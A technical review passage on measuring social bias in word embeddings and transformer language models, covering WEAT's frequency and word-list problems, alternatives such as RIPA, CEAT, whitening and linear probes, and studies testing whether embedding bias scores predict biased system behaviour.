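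Word frequency can distort measures of gender bias. Some researchers expected it to cause little trouble, because words such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most corpora. But Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, found 11.8 million uses of "he" in English Wikipedia and 3.5 million of "she". They then shuffled all of Wikipedia's words at random, five times, and trained new vectors on the results. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but destroys its contexts, so a measure of stereotypes should find no bias in these vectors. With both GloVe and word2vec's method, words that occurred more than about 10,000 times still leaned strongly towards male terms on average. With GloVe, rare words leaned towards female terms.

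This experiment is more convincing than the proof alone, because it needs no assumption about how well the vectors reproduce the table. Valentini and colleagues also tried a measure that uses no vectors and compares how often a word occurs near male and near female terms. Its scores did not clearly depend on frequency, though they leaned slightly towards male terms throughout. But the measure misses indirect associations, such as those through synonyms.

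The frequency of the target words can also make WEAT scores misleading. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) used 1.12 billion tweets to calculate a WEAT score for each of 214 American metropolitan areas, comparing how African American and European American names were associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. The scores had a correlation of 0.23 with residents' average IAT scores, and adjusting for poverty, education, population and region hardly changed this. But after adjusting for how often African American names occurred relative to European American names, the association fell to 0.06 and was no longer significant.

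Their explanation is that positive words are more common than negative ones, and that embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. Rare names therefore end up closer to unpleasant words, regardless of what people write about those who have them. African American names are rarest on Twitter where few Black Americans live, so WEAT gave those areas high scores for anti-Black bias. An association of 0.06 across 214 areas does not rule out a small real link, but a researcher who stopped at the usual adjustments would have reported a much stronger one.

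### "Door" and "curtain"

Ethayarajh and colleagues' other proof concerns tests with a single word in each set. If the two target words have associations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the numerator of the effect size is $s_1 - s_2$. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so

$$d = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{|s_1 - s_2|/2} = \pm 2.$$

The effect size is always at its maximum in one direction or the other, however small the difference between the two associations. If the associations are equal, the effect size is undefined. One example is the comparison of "door" with "curtain".

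| Attribute words | Test statistic | Effect size | p-value | Conclusion from WEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "masculine", "feminine" | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | "Door" is more male |
| "girlish", "boyish" | −0.042 | −2.0 | 0.5 | Inconclusive |
| "woman", "man" | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | "Door" is more female |

By choosing the attribute words, someone could thus make "door" more male or more female than "curtain", apparently with high statistical significance.

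The result is significant because of how the test computes the p-value, which is the share of splits that score strictly higher than the real one. Two words can form only two splits, the real one and one that swaps "door" and "curtain", which has the same test statistic with the opposite sign. When the real statistic is 0.021, the other is −0.021, so no split scores higher and the p-value is 0. When the real statistic is −0.042, the other is 0.042, so one of the two scores higher and the p-value is 0.5. Many statisticians would also count the real split itself, which raises these values to 0.5 and 1, and then no test with one word per set could be significant.

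So the table doesn't show that WEAT finds significant bias between arbitrary words when researchers use it properly. The smallest sets in the original ten tests had six words, which allows 924 splits, and with that many words the effect size can take any value between −2 and 2. The reversal between the first and last rows is more worrying. "Masculine" and "man" both seem reasonable as male terms, yet they lead to opposite conclusions about the same two objects. Larger sets make such reversals less likely but don't rule them out.

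### RIPA

To replace WEAT, Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association (RIPA). For one pair of attribute words it is

$$\beta(w) = \frac{w \cdot (x - y)}{\lVert x - y \rVert},$$

which measures how far the word's vector extends in the direction from $y$ to $x$. With several pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", the direction is the one that best summarises all their differences.

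RIPA does not divide by the separate lengths of $x$ and $y$, so the neutral word "door", whose dot products with "he" and "she" are equal, scores zero even if "he" is much more common than "she". It also does not divide by a standard deviation, so an association a hundredth as large gets a score a hundredth as large. With word2vec's method, if the vectors reproduce the table perfectly, the score is proportional to the logarithm of $p(w \mid x)/p(w \mid y)$, where $p(w \mid x)$ is the probability that $w$ occurs near $x$.

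This lets researchers compare the association in the vectors with the one in the text, which WEAT cannot do. Ethayarajh and colleagues did so for vectors trained on Wikipedia. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength of the gender association was 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors. For 68 stereotyped words, such as "nurse" and "architect", it was 0.253 in the text and 0.450 in the vectors. The association of "nurse" with women was 0.190 in the text and 1.047 in the vectors. Training thus hardly changed the average association for the random words but amplified it for the stereotyped ones, probably because vectors also reflect indirect similarities between words that share many neighbours.

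RIPA has no significance test, because whether an association is due to chance depends on how often the words occurred together in the training text, and the vectors do not record that. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the choice of word pairs makes little difference, provided the pairs differ in roughly the same direction. That condition is plausible for gender in English but harder to meet for pleasant and unpleasant words, which have no natural partners. RIPA can also be interpreted as a ratio of probabilities only when the embeddings compress a table of co-occurrences, and a transformer's contextual vectors do not do this.

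### The multilevel test

Wolfe and colleagues address a different weakness. WEAT compares two differences, so a positive result for young and old people's names could mean that young names lean towards pleasant words and old names towards unpleasant ones. It could also mean that both lean the same way, but to different degrees. Their Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT) reports

1. the usual WEAT effect size;
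2. a separate effect size and p-value for each target set, measuring whether it lies closer to one attribute set than to the other;
3. the four average cosines between target and attribute sets, with their standard deviations.

Each target set can lean significantly towards $A$, towards $B$ or towards neither, which gives nine possible patterns. Among the ten GloVe tests, only flowers versus insects and instruments versus weapons had target sets that leaned significantly in opposite directions. Young and old names both leaned towards pleasant words, with effect sizes of 1.09 and 0.94. Women's names leaned towards family, while men's names leaned significantly towards neither family nor career. African American names had average cosines between −0.01 and 0.02 with every word list they were tested against. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that these names were too rare in the training text to become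 associated with much. An auditor who saw only WEAT's effect size of 1.40 could easily infer that the names were strongly linked with unpleasant words.

In vectors trained on books from each decade, WEAT's effect size for maths, arts and gender rose from 0.07 around 1960 to 1.25 in the 1990s. Yet in every decade from the 1940s on, neither subject on its own was significantly closer to male or female terms. These tests may have missed real associations, since each had only eight words per attribute set. Even so, the rise to 1.25 is weak evidence that an old stereotype had returned.

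ML-EAT still relies on cosines, so word frequency still distorts its results. The average cosines at least let a reader see when a large effect size rests on a difference of 0.02.

### Uncertainty and control words

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object that WEAT averages twice. It first averages each target word's cosines with the attribute words, then treats each average as a single observation. This hides the variation among the individual cosines, which is often much larger than the difference between the groups.

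This can inflate the effect size. For example, suppose the mean associations of two target sets differ by 0.04, and the individual cosines vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.08. With eight words in each attribute set, the expected variance within the target sets is 0.0016 and the effect size is about 0.9. With 25 words in each, averaging removes more of the variation and the effect size rises to about 1.3, even though the vectors are no more biased.

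Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also simulated cosines for two groups of eight words with no real difference between them, and showed one sample with an effect size of 1.27. This example is less damaging than it looks, because they picked the sample for being unusual, and standard formulas imply that fewer than one in a hundred such samples would be as extreme. The permutation test is meant to measure the risk of getting such an effect by chance. Their better point is that the individual cosines in that sample overlapped so much that nobody looking at them would see a clear bias.

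An alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which starts with a rough expectation about the distances between words and updates it with each individual cosine. For each target word, such as "muslim" or "priest", the model estimates the average distance to four groups of attributes: stereotypes of that word's own group, stereotypes of other groups, neutral words about people, and neutral words in general. It assumes that the averages for different target words come from a common distribution, which keeps a few unusual words from dominating. It produces a range of plausible values instead of a single number.

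The neutral words give a comparison that WEAT lacks. The words closest to "muslim" tended to be stereotypes of Muslims, but stereotypes of other religions were also closer than the neutral words. The words closest to "priest" were neutral words about people. Across lists for religion, gender and race, the ranges were wide and the differences between attribute groups were fairly small, so the researchers saw little strong evidence of systematic bias in most cases. With lists this short, a wide range is also compatible with considerable bias. Because the model's data are cosines, it estimates their uncertainty but cannot remove the effects of word frequency.

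Another correction changes the vectors before the test. In many embeddings, vectors crowd together in a few directions, so even unrelated words have positive cosines. The average cosine between random words in one version of GloVe is 0.19. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) subtract the average vector and rescale the space until the vectors vary equally in all directions. After this correction, the effect size for the longest lists of European American and African American names in that version of GloVe fell from 0.95 to 0.24 and was no longer statistically significant. In word2vec, three of the ten tests gained or lost significance.

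The case for the corrected results is stronger for GloVe than for word2vec. Rescaling raised the correlation between GloVe's cosines and people's ratings of word similarity from 0.48 to 0.59 on one standard list, and also raised it on another. For word2vec, the correlation rose slightly on one list and fell slightly on the other, so there is little reason to prefer its new WEAT results to the old ones. The result for career and family words hardly changed in either embedding, which makes it one of the more robust original findings.

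### Who chooses the words

All these methods leave the choice of words to the researcher. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work on bias, seven extracted words from the texts they were studying, and six borrowed from the social sciences. Others used dictionaries, census data, crowd workers or the researchers' own judgment. Often nobody had explained why the words in a list were chosen.

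Some word lists contain words that favor a particular result. The "unpleasant" words from the original IAT include "divorce", "jail", "poverty" and "cancer". If newspapers write more about poverty and prison when they write about one ethnic group, names from that group will lie closer to "unpleasant" words, and WEAT cannot distinguish this from open hostility. A list for domestic work contained "mom" and "mum", so it would link housework to women by definition. A crowd-sourced list for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled".

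Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from published studies, which made it harder to suspect them of picking words to get a result, but they had to alter some lists. Of the 50 African American names in the original IAT, 18 were too rare in GloVe's training text, so the researchers dropped them along with 18 randomly chosen European American names. The test therefore covered only the more common African American names, and frequency may have affected even those.

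Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list matters by training vectors on two sets of book reviews, one of romances and one of history and biography. They measured how close several published lists of female words lay to unpleasant words. Some lists showed barely any difference between the two genres, and others showed a large one. Someone studying how reviewers portray women could therefore have reached either conclusion, depending on which published list they used.

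The permutation test does not measure how much the result depends on the researcher's choice of words. It only reshuffles the words already chosen, so one list of women's names could give a p-value of 0.001 and another list a different result. Antoniak and Mimno recommend repeating the measurement with several lists and documenting where each came from. These checks are voluntary because, as *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) points out, the field has no standard for the evidence needed to trust a bias measure.

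### When the test finds nothing

Schröder and colleagues stress that WEAT can support the claim that a set of vectors contains a particular stereotype but cannot establish that the vectors are free of bias. An effect size of zero means only that the two target sets have the same mean association. Suppose the science words "physics" and "biology" have associations with male terms of 0.10 and −0.10, and the arts words "sculpture" and "poetry" have the same two values. Each word leans towards one gender, but the associations cancel within each set, so the effect size is zero. If all four words leaned towards male terms by exactly 0.10, the standard deviation would be zero and the effect size undefined. ML-EAT's separate result for each target set would reveal the bias in this second case, but detecting it in the first requires looking at individual words.

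A test can also miss a difference because it uses too few words. With eight target words per set, the effect size has to exceed roughly 0.85 to be significant at the 5% level, so even an effect conventionally considered large can go undetected.

The only original word2vec test that failed compared young and old people's names. Its effect size was −0.08 (p = 0.57), against a significant 1.21 in GloVe. Caliskan and colleagues point out that the test had few names and that these were fairly rare in the news articles used to train the word2vec vectors, so the missing effect may be due to noisy vectors. Journalists may also write about old and young people differently from other writers on the web, and the two effect sizes alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

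## Association tests and probes inside transformers

A transformer gives a name a different vector in every sentence and at every layer, so researchers who apply WEAT to a transformer have to choose which sentences and which layer to use. They also have to choose how to combine several vectors into one (pooling), for example when the model splits a rare name into several tokens. Three adaptations keep WEAT's formula but differ in these choices, and they sometimes give opposite results for the same model and words.

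### Template sentences

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts each test word into short sentences that mean little by themselves, such as "This is Katie." and "There is love." SEAT represents each sentence as one vector and applies WEAT's formula to these vectors instead of word vectors. For BERT, it uses the vector at the marker in front of the text; for GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, the vector at the last token; and for ELMo, an older model built from LSTMs, the average over all tokens.

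BERT's SEAT effect size was 0.62 for flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant words, 0.05 for European American and African American names with the same words, and 0.08 for men's and women's names with career and family words. With GloVe vectors averaged over the same sentences, the effect sizes were 1.56, 0.52 and 1.74. May and colleagues warn against concluding from these results that BERT is much less biased, since SEAT, like WEAT, cannot rule out a bias.

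May and colleagues also found signs that the test did not work as intended. Maths versus arts and science versus arts are nearly the same contrast, and the two tests have equally long word lists. Yet BERT's p-values for association with gender were 0.00001 for the maths test and 0.14 for the science test, while GPT's were 0.89 and 0.0001. Another test compared how close men's and women's names are to words about competence. BERT's effect size was −0.81 for the words on their own, 0.39 in the plain sentences and 1.17 in sentences such as "Katie is an engineer", and only the last was significant. They suspect that the templates are less neutral than they look, or that cosine is a poor measure of similarity in these models.

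Templates can also make a result look more certain than it is, because each name appears in several sentences and the permutation test counts every sentence as a separate item. Six sentences about Katie provide little more evidence about women's names in general than one does.

### The word's own vector

A sentence's vector mixes the name with the rest of the sentence. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) kept the templates but took the vector at the position of the test word. In the smaller version of BERT, this raised the effect size for names with career and family words from −0.74 to 0.67. In the smallest GPT-2, it lowered the effect size on the competence test from 0.52 to −0.94.

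Tan and Celis conclude that researchers need both kinds of vector, because each reveals biases that the other doesn't. But if the two show a bias in opposite directions, an auditor has no obvious reason to trust one over the other.

Some of the confusion came from a programming error. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reran the tests and found that the original SEAT code had retrieved ELMo's vectors for characters instead of tokens. Tan and Celis had built on the same code. With the error fixed, ELMo's effect size for names with career and family words rose from −0.38 to 1.38 for sentence vectors and from −0.10 to 1.41 for word vectors.

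The error did not affect BERT, but Husse and Spitz still obtained 1.05 for its sentence vectors on this test, where May and colleagues had obtained 0.08. Husse and Spitz attribute such differences to their cleaned-up templates and to different model versions, so a minor change in the set-up can apparently move the measured bias from near zero to large.

### Sampling natural sentences

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced the templates with sentences that people had written. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) draws on 500 million Reddit comments from 2014. The program

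1. collects comments that contain each test word and computes the word's vector in each;
2. picks one of these vectors at random for every word and calculates WEAT's effect size;
3. repeats step 2 10,000 times, which gives a distribution of effect sizes;
4. combines them into a weighted average.

The average comes from a random-effects model, which medical researchers use to combine trials whose true effects may differ. If $d_i$ is the effect size in sample $i$, $V_i$ its estimated sampling variance and $\tau^2$ the variance between samples, then

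$$\bar d = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{V_i + \tau^2}.$$

If the effect size depends strongly on context, $\tau^2$ is large and all samples count about equally.

For names with career and family words, Guo and Caliskan found an average effect size of 1.31 in ELMo, 0.41 in BERT and 0.34 in GPT-2. The averages were statistically significant in every test, though some had the opposite sign to the stereotype. CEAT's main advantage is that it gives a distribution of effect sizes, which shows how much a bias varies with context in a way that a handful of templates cannot.

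The significance is weaker evidence than it sounds because the calculation treats 10,000 samples as separate studies, even though they all use the same few words. This makes almost any nonzero average significant. In Husse and Spitz's replication, even GPT-2's average of 0.03 for names with career and family words counted as significant. Such a result means that the average for these particular words is probably not exactly zero, but it gives little reason to expect the same from other names.

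The replication also allows a comparison of all three methods on BERT.

| Target words and attributes | Sentence vector, templates | Word vector, templates | Word vector, Reddit (CEAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects; pleasant, unpleasant | 0.93 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| European American, African American names; pleasant, unpleasant | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Men's, women's names; career, family | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
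| Mental, physical disease; temporary, permanent | −0.06 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| European American men's, African American women's names; stereotypes of each | −0.53 | 1.49 | 0.54 |

Across eight tests, the correlation between the first two columns was −0.44. Eight tests are too few to establish a negative relationship, but two measures of the same bias should agree closely, as they did for ELMo (0.84). Sentence vectors gave smaller effects and fewer significant ones than word vectors, and Husse and Spitz recommend word vectors. They reach no firm conclusion on whether to use templates or Reddit comments. Templates tended to give larger effects, but comments gave significant results more often.

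CEAT is also sensitive to the word lists. GPT-2's result for the last row of the table was −0.19 in the original study and 0.48 in the replication. Husse and Spitz think the results differ because they kept compound words such as "fried-chicken", which Guo and Caliskan had shortened to "chicken".

### Vectors in a narrow cone

GPT-2 had the lowest scores in Guo and Caliskan's study, and they concluded that it was the least biased of their four models. The low scores may instead reflect the shape of its vector space. If vectors pointed in all directions equally, the average cosine between random ones would be about 0. In the last layer, Ono and colleagues measured averages of 0.82 for BERT, 0.95 for RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT) and 0.997 for GPT-2. A cosine of 0.997 corresponds to an angle of about four degrees, so nearly all of GPT-2's vectors lie in a narrow cone. This unevenness is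 called anisotropy. Often a few of a vector's several hundred components are so large that they determine the cosine almost entirely.

Suppose the vectors are (10, 1, 1) for "Anna", (10, 4, 2) for "kitchen" and (10, 1, −1) for "office". The cosine of "Anna" is 0.96 with "kitchen" and 0.98 with "office", so "office" looks slightly closer. The 10 is the same for every word, so it does not distinguish them. Without it, the vectors are (1, 1), (4, 2) and (1, −1), and the cosine of "Anna" is 0.95 with "kitchen" and 0 with "office". The large shared component had made the two cosines nearly equal and reversed their order.

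Distortions that affect some words more than others can skew WEAT's results, as in this example. High cosines alone would not, because WEAT's effect size stays the same if all associations shrink by the same factor.

### Whitening the vectors

Whitening, the correction that Ono and colleagues applied to GloVe and word2vec, matters more for transformers. It replaces each vector $x$ with

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu),$$

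where $\mu$ is the average vector and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ evens out that variation.

Ono and colleagues estimated $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from up to 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per transformer. They represented each test word by its average vector over up to 20 sentences and ran the ten original WEAT tests on seven models, including the two static ones. Whitening changed GPT-2's results a great deal. Across all seven models, 12 of the 70 results lost statistical significance after whitening and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in tests of European American and African American names, including all three such tests on BERT.

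| GPT-2 test | Before whitening | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments, weapons; pleasant, unpleasant | −0.87 | 1.05 |
| European American, African American names; pleasant, unpleasant | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| Maths, arts; male, female terms | −0.58 | 0.69 |
| Mental, physical disease; temporary, permanent | −0.01 | 1.55 |

The corrected results are more believable for GPT-2. Before whitening, weapons scored as more pleasant than musical instruments, which is implausible for English text. Whitening also raised the correlation between GPT-2's cosines and people's ratings of word similarity from 0.26 to 0.62 on one standard list.

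The case for whitening is weaker in other models. In a version of RoBERTa trained to produce good sentence vectors, whitening reduced the effect size for instruments and weapons from 1.47 to 0.15. This counts against whitening if the return of the same association in GPT-2 counts in its favour. Whitening gives every direction equal weight, and some directions with little variation may contain mostly noise. The cone also does not reliably predict which results will change. The ordinary RoBERTa had the second-highest average cosine, but only one of its ten results changed in significance.

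Ono and colleagues recommend publishing results both with and without whitening. They used only the last layer and one source of reference text, so a different layer or source might change the results again.

### Training a probe

The methods so far compare whole vectors, although only some directions may relate to pleasantness or gender. A probe is a small classifier that learns the relevant direction from labelled examples. In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) trained a linear classifier to separate pleasant from unpleasant words. A word's score is the dot product of its vector with the direction the classifier learned. In the top layer of GPT-Neo, an open model similar to GPT-3, these scores correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of the words' pleasantness, compared with 0.56 for scores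 based on cosines.

A probe can also compare two words directly. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, asked 13 language models which of two words was more positive and recorded the words' vectors, $h_a$ and $h_b$, inside the model. Their probe uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning pairwise comparisons into scores:

$$\log \frac{P(a \text{ preferred to } b)}{P(b \text{ preferred to } a)} = \theta \cdot (h_a - h_b).$$

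Training finds the direction $\theta$ that best predicts the preferences. Subtracting one vector from the other removes anything they share, so the 10 in the "Anna" example would have no effect.

Tang and colleagues trained the probe on harmless pairs of actions, emotions and numbers. They used a model's own answers as labels where it could answer reliably, and human judgments otherwise. The probe's average error was about 12%, compared with about 16% for a version of WEAT that picks the word closer to the positive examples, a relative reduction of 27%. The advantage was 7.9 percentage points for numbers and about one point for emotions. WEAT needs a positive and a negative set, and a number such as six belongs to neither, since it is larger than one but smaller than ten.

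The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of method. Layers 30% to 60% of the way through the model averaged 95% accuracy, and the others averaged 84%. SEAT and CEAT used vectors from the top layer of BERT and GPT, which may have been a poor choice.

Tang and colleagues then applied the trained probes to social groups. Mistral 7B, an open model from 2023, gives no answer when asked whether Europe or Africa is more positive, but the probes scored the European country higher in 65.6% of pairs. The probes also scored left-wing ideologies higher in every model but one. They did so in 71.3% of pairs for GPT-J, but in only 44.7% for a version of GPT-J trained further on a far-right message board. The score moved in the expected direction after a known change, which is good evidence that the probe responds to something real in the model.

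The individual percentages are less certain. The significance test counts every pair of countries as a separate observation, although the same countries appear in many pairs. The probes might also have learned something other than positivity, such as how common a word is, and applied that to countries.

### Asking a model to reconsider

*Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues' method to study what happens when a model reviews its own answer for bias. It tests four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Each prompt describes "a person" with twelve adjectives, such as "white" or "black" and "tall" or "short". The probe measures the pleasantness of the word "person". Because that word is the same in every prompt, differences in its score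 must come from the context. On a standard list of words, the probe's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.75 to 0.87.

After the models reviewed their answers, the variance of the scores across all the descriptions fell by an average of 73% to 88%, depending on the model. But when Zhang and colleagues calculated an effect size for each pair of opposites, as in WEAT, it moved closer to zero in only 53% to 70% of cases. In every model, some biases became stronger. When Llama 3 reconsidered descriptions that it had first called contrary to expectations, it changed to the neutral answer for 86.5% of those with "heterosexual" but only 48.1% of those with "homosexual".

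The two measures differ partly because the effect size is divided by the standard deviation and the variance is not. If every score moves halfway towards the average, the variance falls by 75% but the effect size stays the same. A large drop in variance may therefore mean only that "person" has become less sensitive to all the adjectives, perhaps because the conversation is longer. The variance still fell by 55% to 82% when the request to reconsider gave no explicit guidance about bias, which supports this interpretation.

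### Information the model does not use

A probe can find a direction for gender even if the model doesn't use gender. Suppose a vector in the screening model has two components, one for whether the applicant has a law degree and one for her gender. If the final step uses only the first, gender has no effect on the decision, but a probe trained to predict gender would still be right every time by using the second. Mistral's vectors could likewise differ between European and African countries in a way that never affects the model's output.

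A probe can also seem to succeed by memorising its training examples. A modern model's vectors have thousands of components, so a linear classifier can almost always separate fifty words perfectly, even with random labels. Researchers therefore have to test the probe on words outside its training set, as Zhang and colleagues did with human ratings.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) used several further controls in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They trained RoBERTa to predict people's professions from short biographies, then trained a probe to predict each person's gender from RoBERTa's vectors. They measured compression instead of accuracy. Compression is the number of bits needed to record everyone's gender without the vectors, divided by the number needed with them. They trained the probe on growing portions of the data and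 tested it on the rest, so a probe that needed many examples got a lower score.

Compression was 4.1 for the trained model but 5.6 for a RoBERTa with random weights. Biographies contain words such as "she" and "Mrs", and even an untrained model's vectors retain traces of them. High compression on this task is therefore not evidence that a model has learned to encode gender.

Their second task was to work out which person a pronoun refers to. With the pronouns masked, the probe had to predict whether professions it had not been trained on were stereotypically male or female. The untrained model scored 0.8, so its vectors were no help, while the trained model scored 2.0. This is much better evidence that training had put a stereotype into the vectors.

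The last control tests whether a model could start using information it does not currently use. Orgad and colleagues retrained the profession model on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. They measured bias as the correlation between the share of women in each profession and the gap in how often the model recognised women and men in it. Balanced data reduced this correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but compression fell only from 4.1 to 3.6. When they retrained only the final layer on the original, unbalanced data, the correlation rose to 0.70, because the vectors still contained information about gender that a new final layer could use. A firm that adapts an existing model to a new task may want to run this check.

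Low compression does not guarantee fairness, however. Removing names and gendered words from the training data reduced compression to 1.7, but the correlation was still 0.70. CEAT scores differed little between models, ranging from 0.22 to 0.29.

Retraining the final layer can show that a classifier could use the information, but not that the current one does. Researchers have to test that by changing the relevant direction inside the running model and checking whether the output changes, as Xie and Al-Moubayed did with features in GPT-2. Tang and colleagues only read the vectors. Zhang and colleagues intervened by setting the weights of one layer at a time to zero, and the drop in variance mostly persisted. But their test examined where in the network the drop arises, and it doesn't show whether the model uses the pleasantness direction when it answers.

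## Whether embedding measures predict biased behaviour

Researchers who tried to remove bias from word vectors generally assumed that this would also reduce bias in the systems built on them, which are harder to test. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no earlier study that had tested this assumption, although about a third of papers on bias in language processing concerned embeddings.

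### Raising and lowering bias in word vectors

To calculate a correlation, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues needed many sets of vectors with different amounts of bias, so they made them. They used word2vec and fastText, a similar method that builds a word's vector partly from its letter sequences. They changed the bias in two ways:

- Before training, they removed up to 5% of the text. Deleting sentences that fit a stereotype ("She was a talented housekeeper") lowered the bias, and deleting sentences that contradicted one raised it.
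- After training, they ran an algorithm that moved chosen pairs of words, such as "she" and "housekeeper", further apart or closer together.

For each set of vectors they calculated WEAT effect sizes, trained a system that used the vectors, and measured the system's bias. One system worked out whom a pronoun refers to (coreference resolution). In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician, and would even if it were "she". This system's bias was how much better it did on sentences that fit the stereotype than on those that contradict it. The other systems detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets, and their bias was the difference in performance between tweets about different groups. They measured performance as either precision (the share of the system's positive answers that were right) or recall (the share of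 the true cases that it found).

No correlation held across all conditions. For coreference, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the system's bias for word2vec vectors but none for fastText vectors. For English hate speech, the pooled results showed no relationship, but they combined two opposite ones. The gap in recall rose with WEAT when the researchers had moved the vectors after training, and fell with WEAT when they had edited the text before training. In Spanish, gender bias showed no positive correlation with WEAT under any condition.

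The direction of a system's bias depended on the embedding method. With unmodified vectors trained on the same English tweets, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women using fastText, and 4 points lower using word2vec.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that nobody should use WEAT to measure progress in removing bias. They tested only static embeddings, but thought more layers were unlikely to produce a correlation that simple vectors lacked. Others soon tested this guess, which was a reasonable one.

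### From static vectors to language models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They measured bias in each model's embeddings with CEAT, the adaptation of WEAT that samples natural sentences, and used the variance of the CEAT scores across social groups as the model's bias. They also calculated the variance across groups in measures of behaviour, such as how often a toxicity classifier built on the model wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned each group. If CEAT predicted behaviour, models with uneven CEAT scores would also treat the groups unevenly.

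Most correlations were weak, and some were negative. This may have been because CEAT used pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the behaviours concerned toxicity. Cao and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words, hand-picked from a set of labelled comments. The table shows each correlation before and after this change.

| Behaviour | Gender | Race | Religion |
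|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, toxic comments | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| False alarms, hate speech | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |

Eight of the nine correlations rose, which suggests that mismatched words had hidden part of the relationship. But many were still too weak to be statistically significant, and the 0.91 comes from only 12 models, because the others were unsuitable for generating text. The correlations for the toxicity classifier rose least, even though the new words came from the same comments that the researchers used for that classifier, so matching the words is not enough on its own.

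The behaviour-level measures may be partly at fault. When Cao and colleagues changed GPT-2's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks the next token, the share of its continuations that a classifier rated negative went from 4.6% to 15.6%. A measure that depends so much on an arbitrary setting will not correlate well with other measures unless all studies use the same setting.

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) reported a few strong correlations between embedding measures and biased behaviour. The researchers trained five BERT-type models to predict people's professions from short biographies, and measured the gap between how often each model recognised men's and women's professions. Tan and Celis's version of WEAT, which uses the word's own vector instead of the sentence's, correlated strongly with this gap. Other measures correlated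 with it much less.

With five models, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Most of the correlations were also negative. Delobelle and colleagues say they expected this because a larger gap means more bias, but a larger WEAT effect size normally means more bias too, so the correlations should be positive. They advise against embedding-based measures in general but accept Tan and Celis's version as a supplement to tests of behaviour. Orgad and colleagues' results support the general advice, since CEAT scores hardly differed between versions of RoBERTa whose behaviour differed greatly.

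### Matching the words to the behaviour

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues thought their coreference test matched the WEAT lists about as closely as possible, because both concern careers. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, disagreed. The WEAT lists contrast career with family, and maths or science with the arts, whereas the coreference sentences are about occupations such as physician and secretary. A set of vectors could link maths with men without linking physicians with men.

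They therefore took the words for WEAT from the test data. For coreference, the target words were stereotypically male and female jobs, and the attribute words were "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they looked for words typical of hateful tweets, of harmless tweets, and of tweets about (or apparently by) each group. They then made 45 versions of the vectors for each comparison, changing the bias in the same two ways. The table gives the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the systems' bias, over both embedding methods and several performance measures.

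| System and type of bias | Original WEAT lists | Words from the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

The coreference result is the strongest evidence that an embedding-level measure can predict behaviour. It is also partly causal, because the systems' behaviour changed when Katô and Miyao changed the vectors.

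But they changed both the words used to measure WEAT and the words used to raise and lower the bias. They used job words for both in one test, but when they measured WEAT with the original lists, they altered the bias using words about maths, arts and family. This may have left the vectors for "physician" and "secretary" largely unchanged, in which case the coreference systems would probably have differed little in their bias about jobs. So the near-zero correlations in the first column do not show that the original lists would fail on vectors whose job associations varied.

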